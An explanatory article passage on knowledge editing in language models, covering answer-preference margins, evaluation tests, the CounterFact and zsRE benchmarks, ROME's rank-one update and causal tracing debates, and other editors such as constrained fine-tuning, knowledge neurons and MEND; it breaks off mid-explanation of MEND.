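# Changing a Fact in a Language Model with a Small Weight Update: When the Preferred Answer Flips, and How Reliably

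## What does it mean for a model to prefer one answer to another?

Knowledge editing alters a small part of a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, to change a fact the model has learned. Researchers took it up because facts go out of date and models get some of them wrong, while retraining a large model is expensive and can damage what it already does well. In a typical experiment, researchers take a model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" and try to make it answer "Paris". They choose a false answer because the model has probably not learned it from its training text, so if the edited model answers "Paris", the edit is the likely cause.

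Researchers define a model's answer in several ways, and whether such an edit worked depends on the definition. To see how the definitions differ, one needs to know how a model produces a word from a prompt.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019 and that appears in much of the editing research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For any prompt the model computes one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z(a) is the logit of token a, its probability is

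p(a) = exp(z(a)) / (sum of exp(z(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary).

To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

Researchers often work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.27 has one of about −1.3, and a probability of 0.002 has one of about −6.2. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add.

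The logits come out of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a vector (1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each layer makes two additions to each vector. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the vector at the final token. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for one token at one layer roughly as follows, with h for the vector, a for attention's contribution and m for the MLP's:

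new h = h + a + m, where m = W_proj σ( W_fc γ(h + a) ).

Here γ rescales the vector to a standard size. The matrix W_fc expands it to 6,400 numbers, σ sets most of the negative ones to roughly zero, and the matrix W_proj reduces the result to 1,600 numbers. A single W_proj in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, less than one per cent of the model's total. Many editing methods change only this matrix, in one or a few middle layers.

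### The two answers and the margin

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. Here the original answer, which the pretrained model favours, is Seattle, and the new answer is Paris. A prompt states the subject and relation and leaves out the object.

To say that a model prefers one answer to another is shorthand for a piece of arithmetic:

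margin = log p(new answer | prompt) − log p(original answer | prompt).

Suppose the unedited model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.27 and "Paris" 0.002. The margin is −6.2 − (−1.3), or about −4.9, so the model prefers the original answer. An edit flips the preference when it moves the margin from negative to positive. The 0.27 is realistic. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and the correct token had an average probability of only 27.0%. A model can give the correct answer when prompted and still put most of its probability on other tokens.

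When both answers are single tokens, the margin is the difference between their logits, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. The other 50,255 logits don't affect it. This makes the margin easy to analyse, but it also means that a positive margin doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer is the model's most likely next token.

### Three tests that all go by the name of success

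The weakest test, the preference test, requires only a positive margin, meaning that the new answer is more probable than the original one. The stricter top-answer test requires the new answer to be the most probable continuation in the whole vocabulary. In the free-answer test, the model writes its own text and a scorer looks for the new answer in it. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) draws much the same distinctions and shows that different benchmarks use different tests.

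The table gives invented probabilities for the Space Needle prompt before an edit, after a weak edit and after a strong one. We assume that no token in the "all other" row has a probability above 0.05.

| Next token | Before | Weak edit | Strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle (original answer) | 0.270 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Paris (new answer) | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.620 |
| London | 0.003 | 0.310 | 0.080 |
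| All other tokens together | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.290 |
| Margin | −4.9 | +1.4 | +4.1 |
| Preference test | fails | passes | passes |
| Top-answer test | fails | fails | passes |

The weak edit has made "Paris" four times as probable as "Seattle", so the preference has flipped. But the edit has also raised the probability of "London", which the model would now write with greedy decoding. A paper that used the preference test would count this edit as a success, even though a user who asked the model where the Space Needle stands would get "London" instead of "Paris".

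The table doesn't show whether a model passes the free-answer test, because that depends on what follows the first token. A model might begin with "Paris" and go on to mention a Paris Street in Seattle. It might also begin with "the" and name Paris a few words later, which fails the top-answer test but passes the free-answer test. One real prompt, from *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), is "What airport is China United Airlines part of?", with the reference answer "Beijing Nanyuan Airport". A model may well reply with a full sentence that starts with the airline's name, so its first token would have nothing to do with any airport.

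All three tests are currently used. *MetaKE* (2026) follows common practice and uses the preference test. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) count an edit as reliable if the new answer is the model's top answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores only text that the model has generated, checking it for both the new answer and the original one. The same editor can score far better on one test than on another, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

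### Answers of several tokens

Many answers are longer than one token, which complicates the comparison. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on. To compute it, researchers feed the model the answer's earlier tokens and read off the probability of each next one, a procedure called teacher forcing. This measures how probable the answer is under the model, but the model never has to produce the answer by itself.

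How much teacher forcing matters depends on the scoring rule. For the top-answer test, Park and colleagues require every token of the new answer to be the greedy choice at its step. Teacher forcing doesn't inflate this score, because a model that meets the condition would also write the same tokens under greedy decoding, though it might not stop there. It can inflate scores that give partial credit. A common rule averages over tokens, so three correct tokens out of four score 0.75, as Pohl and colleagues explain. Suppose the target answer is "Beijing Nanyuan Airport" and each word is one token. A model whose first choice is "Shanghai" gets the first token wrong. The scorer then feeds it "Beijing", after which it may well get "Nanyuan" and "Airport" right, scoring two thirds on an answer it would never have given. *KLOD* (2026) uses teacher forcing for its main scores, as is standard, and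 adds a check on 500 cases in which the model writes without seeing the correct tokens.

When answers have several tokens, passing the top-answer test no longer guarantees passing the preference test. Suppose the new answer's two tokens have probabilities 0.40 and 0.50, each the highest at its step, and the original answer's have 0.35 and 0.99. Greedy decoding produces the new answer, but its total probability is 0.20, against about 0.35 for the original answer, so the margin is negative.

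When two answers differ in length, which one the model prefers can depend on how they are scored. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.10, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, which multiply to 0.06. The short answer has the higher total log-probability (−2.3 against −2.8), but the long answer has the higher average per token (−0.9 against −2.3). Neither measure is obviously right. The total gives the actual probability that the model would write the answer, while the average removes a penalty for length that has nothing to do with the fact. The choice can change the sign of a margin, and therefore whether an edit is judged to have worked.

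### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the evidence on editing comes from two test sets. The older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with short answers, and its editing version has 19,086 records. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. The usual score is the top-answer test, often with partial credit. Because the scorers draw the unrelated question at random, it seldom concerns anything close to the edited fact, and Meng and colleagues found that it detects damage poorly.

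zsRE has a more basic limitation for anyone interested in reversals. Its answers are true, and a record names no original answer to compare them with. The model may know the fact already. Unedited GPT-2 XL gets 22.2% on the answers that the edits are supposed to install, and in *AlphaEdit* (2024) the figure for Meta's LLaMA3-8B is 37.0%.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to make the task harder. It has 21,919 records, each pairing a true original answer with a false new one. In one record, the prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the original answer is Ankara and the new answer is Glasgow. The record also has two paraphrase prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. One such subject is the Turkish Red Crescent, which also has its headquarters in Ankara, and editing the fact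 about the university should not change the model's answer for the Red Crescent to Glasgow.

The main scores all use the preference test. The efficacy score is the share of records in which the edited model finds the new answer more probable than the original one on the edited prompt. The paraphrase score is the same share on the paraphrase prompts. The neighbourhood score uses the opposite comparison, because the original answer should remain more probable on those prompts. Each score also has a magnitude, which is the average difference between the two probabilities, whereas the margin is the difference between their logarithms.

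Meng and colleagues combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. When they fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, without limiting the size of the change, efficacy was 100.0, paraphrase 96.6 and neighbourhood 10.3. The ordinary average of these scores is 69.0, while the harmonic mean is 25.5, which seems fairer because the edit also affected nearly all the neighbours.

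### Why efficacy is not a reversal rate

An efficacy score can overstate how often an edit flipped the preference, because it includes cases in which the model already preferred the false answer. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in 22.2% of CounterFact cases and GPT-J in 16.3%, probably because the models had not learned some of the facts. CounterFact takes its false answers from objects that occur with the same relation elsewhere, so a model may easily prefer a famous city to an obscure correct one. Newer models start lower, at 7.85% for LLaMA3-8B in *AlphaEdit* and 9.5% for LongCat-Flash-Lite, which Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edited in *EngramEdit*.

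Efficacy can be corrected for the cases that already had a positive margin before editing. Let P be the share of cases with a positive margin before editing and E the share afterwards. If no edit turns a positive margin negative, the reversal rate among cases that did not start with a positive margin is (E − P) / (1 − P). For GPT-2 XL, an efficacy of 60% would mean a reversal rate of about 49%. The correction hardly changes scores of 99%, but middling scores overstate the reversal rate more.

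Park and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only those CounterFact facts that the unedited model itself produces. Efficacy then starts at 0.0, and every successful edit reverses the model's preference. The results therefore hold only for facts the model had learned well enough to produce. The filter does not work for zsRE, where LLaMA3's replies often open with words like "the" or "he". Requiring correct answers to both the edited and the unrelated questions would leave only 144 of the 19,086 records.

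A filter of this kind doesn't help when editing has wrecked the model. *AlphaEdit* reports results for GPT-2 XL after 2,000 edits with MEND, a method that trains a second network to compute the weight changes. Efficacy was 50.8% on CounterFact but 0.0% on zsRE. The other CounterFact scores explain the discrepancy. The paraphrase score was also 50.8%, and the neighbourhood score was 49.2%, which is 100% minus 50.8%. A model would produce this pattern if it ranked the two answers in the same order regardless of the prompt. The new answer would rank first about half the time by chance, and the preference test would count those cases as successful edits.

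## How does a rank-one update install a new answer?

Meng and colleagues used CounterFact to test their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes a single W_proj matrix in a middle layer, and many later editors reuse its parts. It began as an experiment on where models store facts. If a model keeps its facts in a particular place, changing the weights there should change a fact. ROME therefore combines a search for the right place with a formula for the change. The formula has held up well, better than the argument for the place.

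### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact. They ran the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, they record the vector of every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The later layers now receive a garbled subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
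3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the vector with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the restored run, the restored vector carries information about the subject that later layers can turn into the answer. The vector's indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the information is as it moves through the model.

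Over 1,000 prompts, noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Two regions of the map stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which was expected because the model computes its next token from there. The other was the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle", which GPT-2 XL splits in two) in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 for that token raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

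Meng and colleagues then tested whether attention or the MLPs produced this effect. Restoring the contribution of one layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention contributions only 1.6. They also restored a vector while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of theirs. The middle MLPs seem to change the subject's vector in a way that the answer depends on, and this change seems to be complete by the higher layers.

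These averages don't hold for every fact. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token is in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame", presumably because a French title makes a French city likely.

The general pattern carries over to other models. Meng and colleagues found it in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, although attention in the first layers mattered more there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports the same site in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applied causal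 tracing to SpiritLM, a model that handles both text and speech, and found weaker but detectable traces when the input was spoken.

Meng and colleagues proposed from their maps that an MLP in a middle layer receives a vector that encodes the subject and adds properties of that subject to it. In their account, attention in the upper layers later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, so editing the fact would require changing only one of them.

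### The matrix as a memory

ROME treats the input of W_proj as a key and its output as a value, so multiplying a key by the matrix looks up its value.

A matrix can work as a memory in this sense. Suppose the keys k₁, k₂ and so on all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and let

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + ...

Multiplying W by k₁ gives exactly v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and the products of k₁ with the other keys are all 0. But a key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 coordinates, so at most 6,400 keys can be orthogonal to one another, and the layer receives a different key for almost every token in every context. Real keys therefore overlap, and looking up one also returns a little of the values stored at others. An edit that writes a new value at one key will disturb the values at other keys, and an editing method can only keep that disturbance small.

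### Choosing the key and the value

To find the key k* for the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues feed the model text that ends with the subject and record the input to W_proj at the last subject token, using layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. This vector varies somewhat with the preceding words, so they average it over several random prefixes generated by the model. The averaging helps a little, as the combined CounterFact score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without prefixes. However, the original code did not use the averaged key consistently, and as a result a single edit could wreck the model.

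The key contains nothing about the relation. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the words about location come after the subject, and in a GPT model a token receives information only from earlier tokens. The key is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the building's city, its architect or its height, and after the edit the layer outputs the new value in all of these cases. The new value has to make the model predict "Paris" when the prompt is about the building's city, without changing the rest of what the model has learned about the building.

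Meng and colleagues find such a value, called v*, by optimisation. They leave all the weights as they are, replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with an adjustable vector z, and improve z step by step by gradient descent. The loss to be minimised has two parts:

L(z) is the average of −log p(new answer | prefix + prompt) over prefixes, plus a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".

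Both parts are computed with z in place. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which the model starts to treat the subject as a different kind of thing. They saw an example when they used another method, constrained fine-tuning, to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland in GPT-2 XL. The model then described the island as a university campus.

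The original answer doesn't appear in this loss, so its probability falls only because the probabilities have to add up to one. ROME's search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05. Since −log 0.95 is about 0.05, stopping early means the new answer has a probability of roughly 95% on a typical prefixed prompt. That leaves at most about 5% for the original answer, so the margin is at least log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, well above the margin of zero at which the preference flips.

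### Deriving the update

It remains to change the weights so that the layer outputs v* when it receives k*. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys that W already handles, and V a matrix with the corresponding values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is the best fit to these pairs in the least-squares sense, which means that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The assumption is mild because the equation holds automatically if we take the old values to be W's current outputs, so that V = WK.

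The edited matrix W′ should map k* to v* exactly and otherwise fit the old pairs as closely as possible. So we minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*. The usual method is to introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each coordinate of the constraint, and look for a stationary point of

½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k* − v*).

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ.

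Now write C for KKᵀ and subtract the equation for the old matrix. The terms with V cancel:

(W′ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ.

Multiplying on the right by the inverse of C, which is symmetric, gives the form of the update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

To find Λ, put this into the constraint W′k* = v*. The product (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, so we can divide by it:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The numerator is the gap between the value we want and the value the layer now gives. The update is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one. It changes nearly all of the roughly 10 million weights in W_proj, but 8,000 numbers determine it, 1,600 in the column and 6,400 in the row.

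Nobody has a list of all the keys a layer handles, so C has to be estimated from a sample. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys from all tokens, not only names. The average of kkᵀ over this sample can replace the sum over all keys because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update.

The formula also gives the effect on every other key. For any key k,

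W′k = Wk + s(k)(v* − Wk*), where s(k) = ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The number s(k) is the whitened similarity between k and the edited key k*. It is 1 at k*, and a key with s(k) = 0.2 receives a fifth of the change. "Whitened" refers to the factor C⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions that are common among ordinary keys. Two keys that overlap only in those directions have low similarity, so an edit to one has little effect on the other.

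### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have two coordinates each. Let W be the identity matrix, so that W maps every key to itself, and let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4. We would get this C if the layer had received the key (1, 0) once and the key (0, 1) four times. The key k* = (1, 1) now gives (1, 1), and we want it to give v* = (1, 3).

- The gap v* − Wk* is (0, 2).
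- C⁻¹k* is (1, 0.25), and its product with k* is 1.25.
- Λ is (0, 2) divided by 1.25, which is (0, 1.6).
- The update Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (1.6, 0.4).

Adding the update to the identity gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (1.6, 1.4). Here is what it does to several keys.

| Key | Value before | Value after | Whitened similarity to k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 |
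| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1.6) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | 0.2 |
| (1, −4) | (1, −4) | (1, −4) | 0 |

The common key (0, 1) shifts by only 0.4, while the rare key (1, 0) shifts by 1.6. Both are at the same ordinary angle to k*, so the difference comes entirely from C. The key (1, −1) shifts by 1.2 even though it is at a right angle to k*. The key (1, −4) does not shift at all, although it is not at a right angle to k*.

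Correcting for C reduces the damage to the old keys. Without it, the update would have the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both shift by 1. Counting the common key four times, the total squared damage would be 1 + 4 = 5. With C it is 1.6² + 4 × 0.4² = 3.2, and no other change that sends k* to v* does less.

### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact by editing one fact at a time, using 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. They compared it with MEND and two kinds of fine-tuning. Both kinds adjust the weights of one layer by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how far each weight can move. All scores below use the preference test.

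| Editor | GPT-2 XL: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | GPT-J: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

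This was a striking result in 2022. Every editor in the table could flip the preference on the edited prompt, so their efficacy scores barely differ. Plain fine-tuning also changed the answers to neighbouring prompts, while constrained fine-tuning preserved those answers but failed on about half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both, though it lowered the neighbourhood score by three or four points.

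After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer an average probability 97.9 percentage points higher than the original answer on the edited prompt, so the new answer must nearly always have been the model's top answer. Most preferences also flipped on paraphrases, but the average difference was smaller, at 62.7 points.

ROME's lead was smaller on zsRE. It scored 99.8% on the edited questions and 88.1% on rewordings, where a version of MEND trained on zsRE scored 99.3%. Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts that GPT-2 XL wrote after 50 different edits. When asked which text was more consistent with the new fact, the volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to pick ROME's than constrained fine-tuning's, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

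### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues took these results as support for their account of storage. They also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, and it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were largest. When they edited attention in the upper layers instead, the model gave the new answer on the edited prompt but completely failed to generalise to paraphrases.

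That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the result holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, then a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6 than one that traces to layer 18. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited each with ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the possible gain in the new answer's probability.

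Tracing barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. A statistical model based only on the edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced most strongly to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME could still change them at layer 6. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

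Success was so high almost everywhere that it may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Paraphrase scores varied much more, but the choice of layer accounted for only 28% of that variation, and tracing added just 2.4 points. The result also held for other editing methods, for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Hase and colleagues then tried versions of the task that were closer to tracing: erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model produce the correct answer when noise was added to the subject. Only the last, which copies the set-up of tracing, showed a noticeable link to the tracing results, and even there tracing explained about 3% more of the variation.

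I don't think this refutes causal tracing as a description of the model. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing the importance of the last subject token, which is still where ROME-style editors write. Their explanation is that tracing finds where information about the fact is present during a normal run, whereas an editor needs a place from which it can override that information. ROME searches for a vector v* that makes all the later layers together produce the new answer. It can therefore succeed at a layer that contributed little to the original answer, as long as the later layers respond to what it writes there.

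A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where a fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show this for truthfulness in general, though not for single facts. Earlier work had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) in Alpaca-7B as where the model represents truthfulness. With the original, fairly crude intervention, changing those heads made answers more truthful, while changing random heads mostly did not. Wang and Veitch then optimised the intervention for each set of heads. Random sets then often worked as well as the chosen one, and both worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

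### Better maps, and more than one route

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), the main reply to Hase and colleagues, accepts their point about causal tracing but not their general conclusion. Guo and colleagues argue that tracing measures only effects on the final output, and so tends to favour the components that extract an answer over those that look it up. To find the lookup layers directly, they trained simple classifiers to read the sports of 1,567 athletes from the model's internal vectors, and selected the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to install a wrong sport, and compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of weights chosen by tracing or at random.

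The choice of layers made a large difference on harder tests. When Guo and colleagues asked about the edited athletes in multiple-choice form, only the edits to lookup layers carried over usefully. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested the models on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly replaced knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. When they instead changed the sport of every player in one sport to golf, most choices of layers did about equally well.

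These experiments used fine-tuning on 16 or 64 facts at once, so they don't test ROME's formula. But they show why both sides can be right. If the aim is only to make the model prefer a new answer on a given prompt, editing any of many layers can work, as Hase and colleagues found. If the original answer should also be hard to recover, it may matter much more whether the edit reaches the layers that look up that answer.

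More recent work suggests why an edit can work at so many layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only the chosen layers process Merkel's name, and filled the skipped layers with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers to process the name. They ran this test on 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

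In most cases, no single layer was enough. The average path had about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. At least one layer was skipped in 33% of LLaMA's paths and 79% of Qwen's. For about four facts in five, the search also found a second, longer path through deeper layers. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works when it intervenes at a step the computation depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there. They caution that a path that works under intervention may play no part in a normal run.

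Even the idea that a model looks up one stored answer may be too simple, because a subject and relation can have different correct objects at different times, as with a footballer's club or a country's president. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied four models on prompts that specify a time and found that the models select among competing objects through two parallel routes. ROME takes its key from the subject alone and optimizes for one new answer, so it doesn't provide for choosing among objects by time.

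In practice, editors can avoid the dispute by trying different layers and keeping those that work best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* does this. Relying on tracing alone would be risky, because the paper found that the rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one diffusion model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in the other, Dream.

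## What other ways are there to compute a small update?

ROME changes one matrix and computes the change with a formula. Other methods change different weights, compute the change differently or protect different parts of the model's behaviour. The simplest method is to train the model a little more on the new fact while limiting how much its weights can change.

### Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight

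Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, began with what an editor would ideally do: minimise the loss on the new facts without letting the loss on all other facts rise by more than a small amount. Checking the loss on every other fact is expensive, so they limited the weights instead:

minimise the average of −log p(new answer | prompt), subject to |θᵢ − θᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every weight i,

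where θᵢ⁰ is the weight's original value. The idea is that a model's loss changes smoothly with its weights, so small changes should do little harm elsewhere. After each gradient step, any weight outside its allowed range moves back to the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.004, a weight that started at 0.130 and has reached 0.137 goes back to 0.134. Zhu and colleagues also tried limiting the overall length of the change, but the limit on each weight gave more stable results.

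They tested this on BERT-Base, a model with 110 million weights that fills in blanked-out words. Before editing, it got 28.9% of the facts in their test set right. They then changed 32 facts by training only the model's first block (one attention layer and one MLP). The scores below are from the top-answer test, on prompts worded differently from the training text.

| Limit ε | Edited facts correct | Other facts correct |
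|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |
| None | 75.0% | 0.3% |

Without a limit, training on 32 facts made the model fail on nearly everything else it could answer before. The limit prevents most of this damage, but the user has to choose ε, and no value in the table gives both a high success rate and intact knowledge. The trade-off was milder when Zhu and colleagues first trained the model on the whole set of facts. That model answered 50.5% correctly before editing, and after the best edit it answered 43.4% of the other facts and 77.8% of the edited ones correctly.

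For their comparison with ROME, Meng and colleagues applied the same rule to a single W_proj matrix in GPT models. They clamped every weight to its allowed range after each step and stopped once the loss reached 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of about 97% for the new answer. This is the version that preserved neighbouring answers but failed on about half of the paraphrases.

### Changing a few neurons

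Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, changed far fewer weights. Their method relies on another way of writing the MLP's output, as a weighted sum of the columns of W_proj:

m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + ...

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which is the i-th coordinate of the key, and wᵢ is the matching column. If only a few neurons contribute to a fact, changing their columns might be enough to change the fact.

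To find these neurons, Dai and colleagues raise one activation gradually from zero to its normal value āᵢ and add up the effect on the probability P of the correct answer:

attribution of neuron i = āᵢ × (integral from s = 0 to 1 of ∂P/∂aᵢ, evaluated at aᵢ = sāᵢ).

As written, the formula varies only neuron i, so the attribution equals P with the neuron at its normal value minus P with it at zero. Dai and colleagues approximate it in 20 steps. For each prompt, they select the neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score, then keep only those selected for most wordings of the fact. This left about four neurons per fact in BERT-Base, mostly in the top layers.

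Before editing, they drop any neuron shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. They then change the columns of the remaining neurons:

new wᵢ = wᵢ − t + 8t′,

where t and t′ are the word embeddings of the original and new answers, the vectors that represent those words in the model. With 768 numbers per column, an edit changes about 3,000 weights.

Dai and colleagues tried this on ten facts from each of 34 relations. The new answer became the model's top answer in 34.4% of cases, while the original answer lost first place in 48.5%, so a third answer must have taken over in about 14% of cases. Changing the same number of random neurons never made the new answer the top one, so the choice of neurons matters. But the multiplier 8 is the same for every fact, whereas ROME searches for a value that makes the new answer probable, which may explain part of the low success rate.

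### Networks trained to edit

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) doubted that limiting the change to the weights would protect a model's behaviour, because neural networks are highly non-linear. Their KnowledgeEditor is a second network that predicts the weight change. They train it on many example edits, with the constraint that all other predictions stay the same. Solving this constrained problem exactly is intractable, so they replace the constraint with a penalty.

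The second network reads the question, the old answer and the new answer. For each matrix W that it edits, it returns a mask M, an offset B and a step size α, which modify the ordinary fine-tuning gradient G:

W′ = W − α(M ⊙ G) + B,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. M and B have as many entries as W, so KnowledgeEditor restricts both to rank one, which keeps the second network to a manageable size.

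MEND, from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, makes better use of the gradient. It relies on the fact that the gradient of a weight matrix at one token has rank one. Suppose the matrix receives the key k and outputs z = Wk. Weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss L at this token only through output zᵢ, and zᵢ changes by kⱼ for each unit of change in Wᵢⱼ. By the chain rule,

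∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) kⱼ.

If δ is the vector of derivatives ∂L/∂zᵢ, the whole gradient is δkᵀ. For example, δ = (3, −1) and k = (1, 2) give a gradient with rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2), both multiples of k. For a prompt with several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one such matrix per token.

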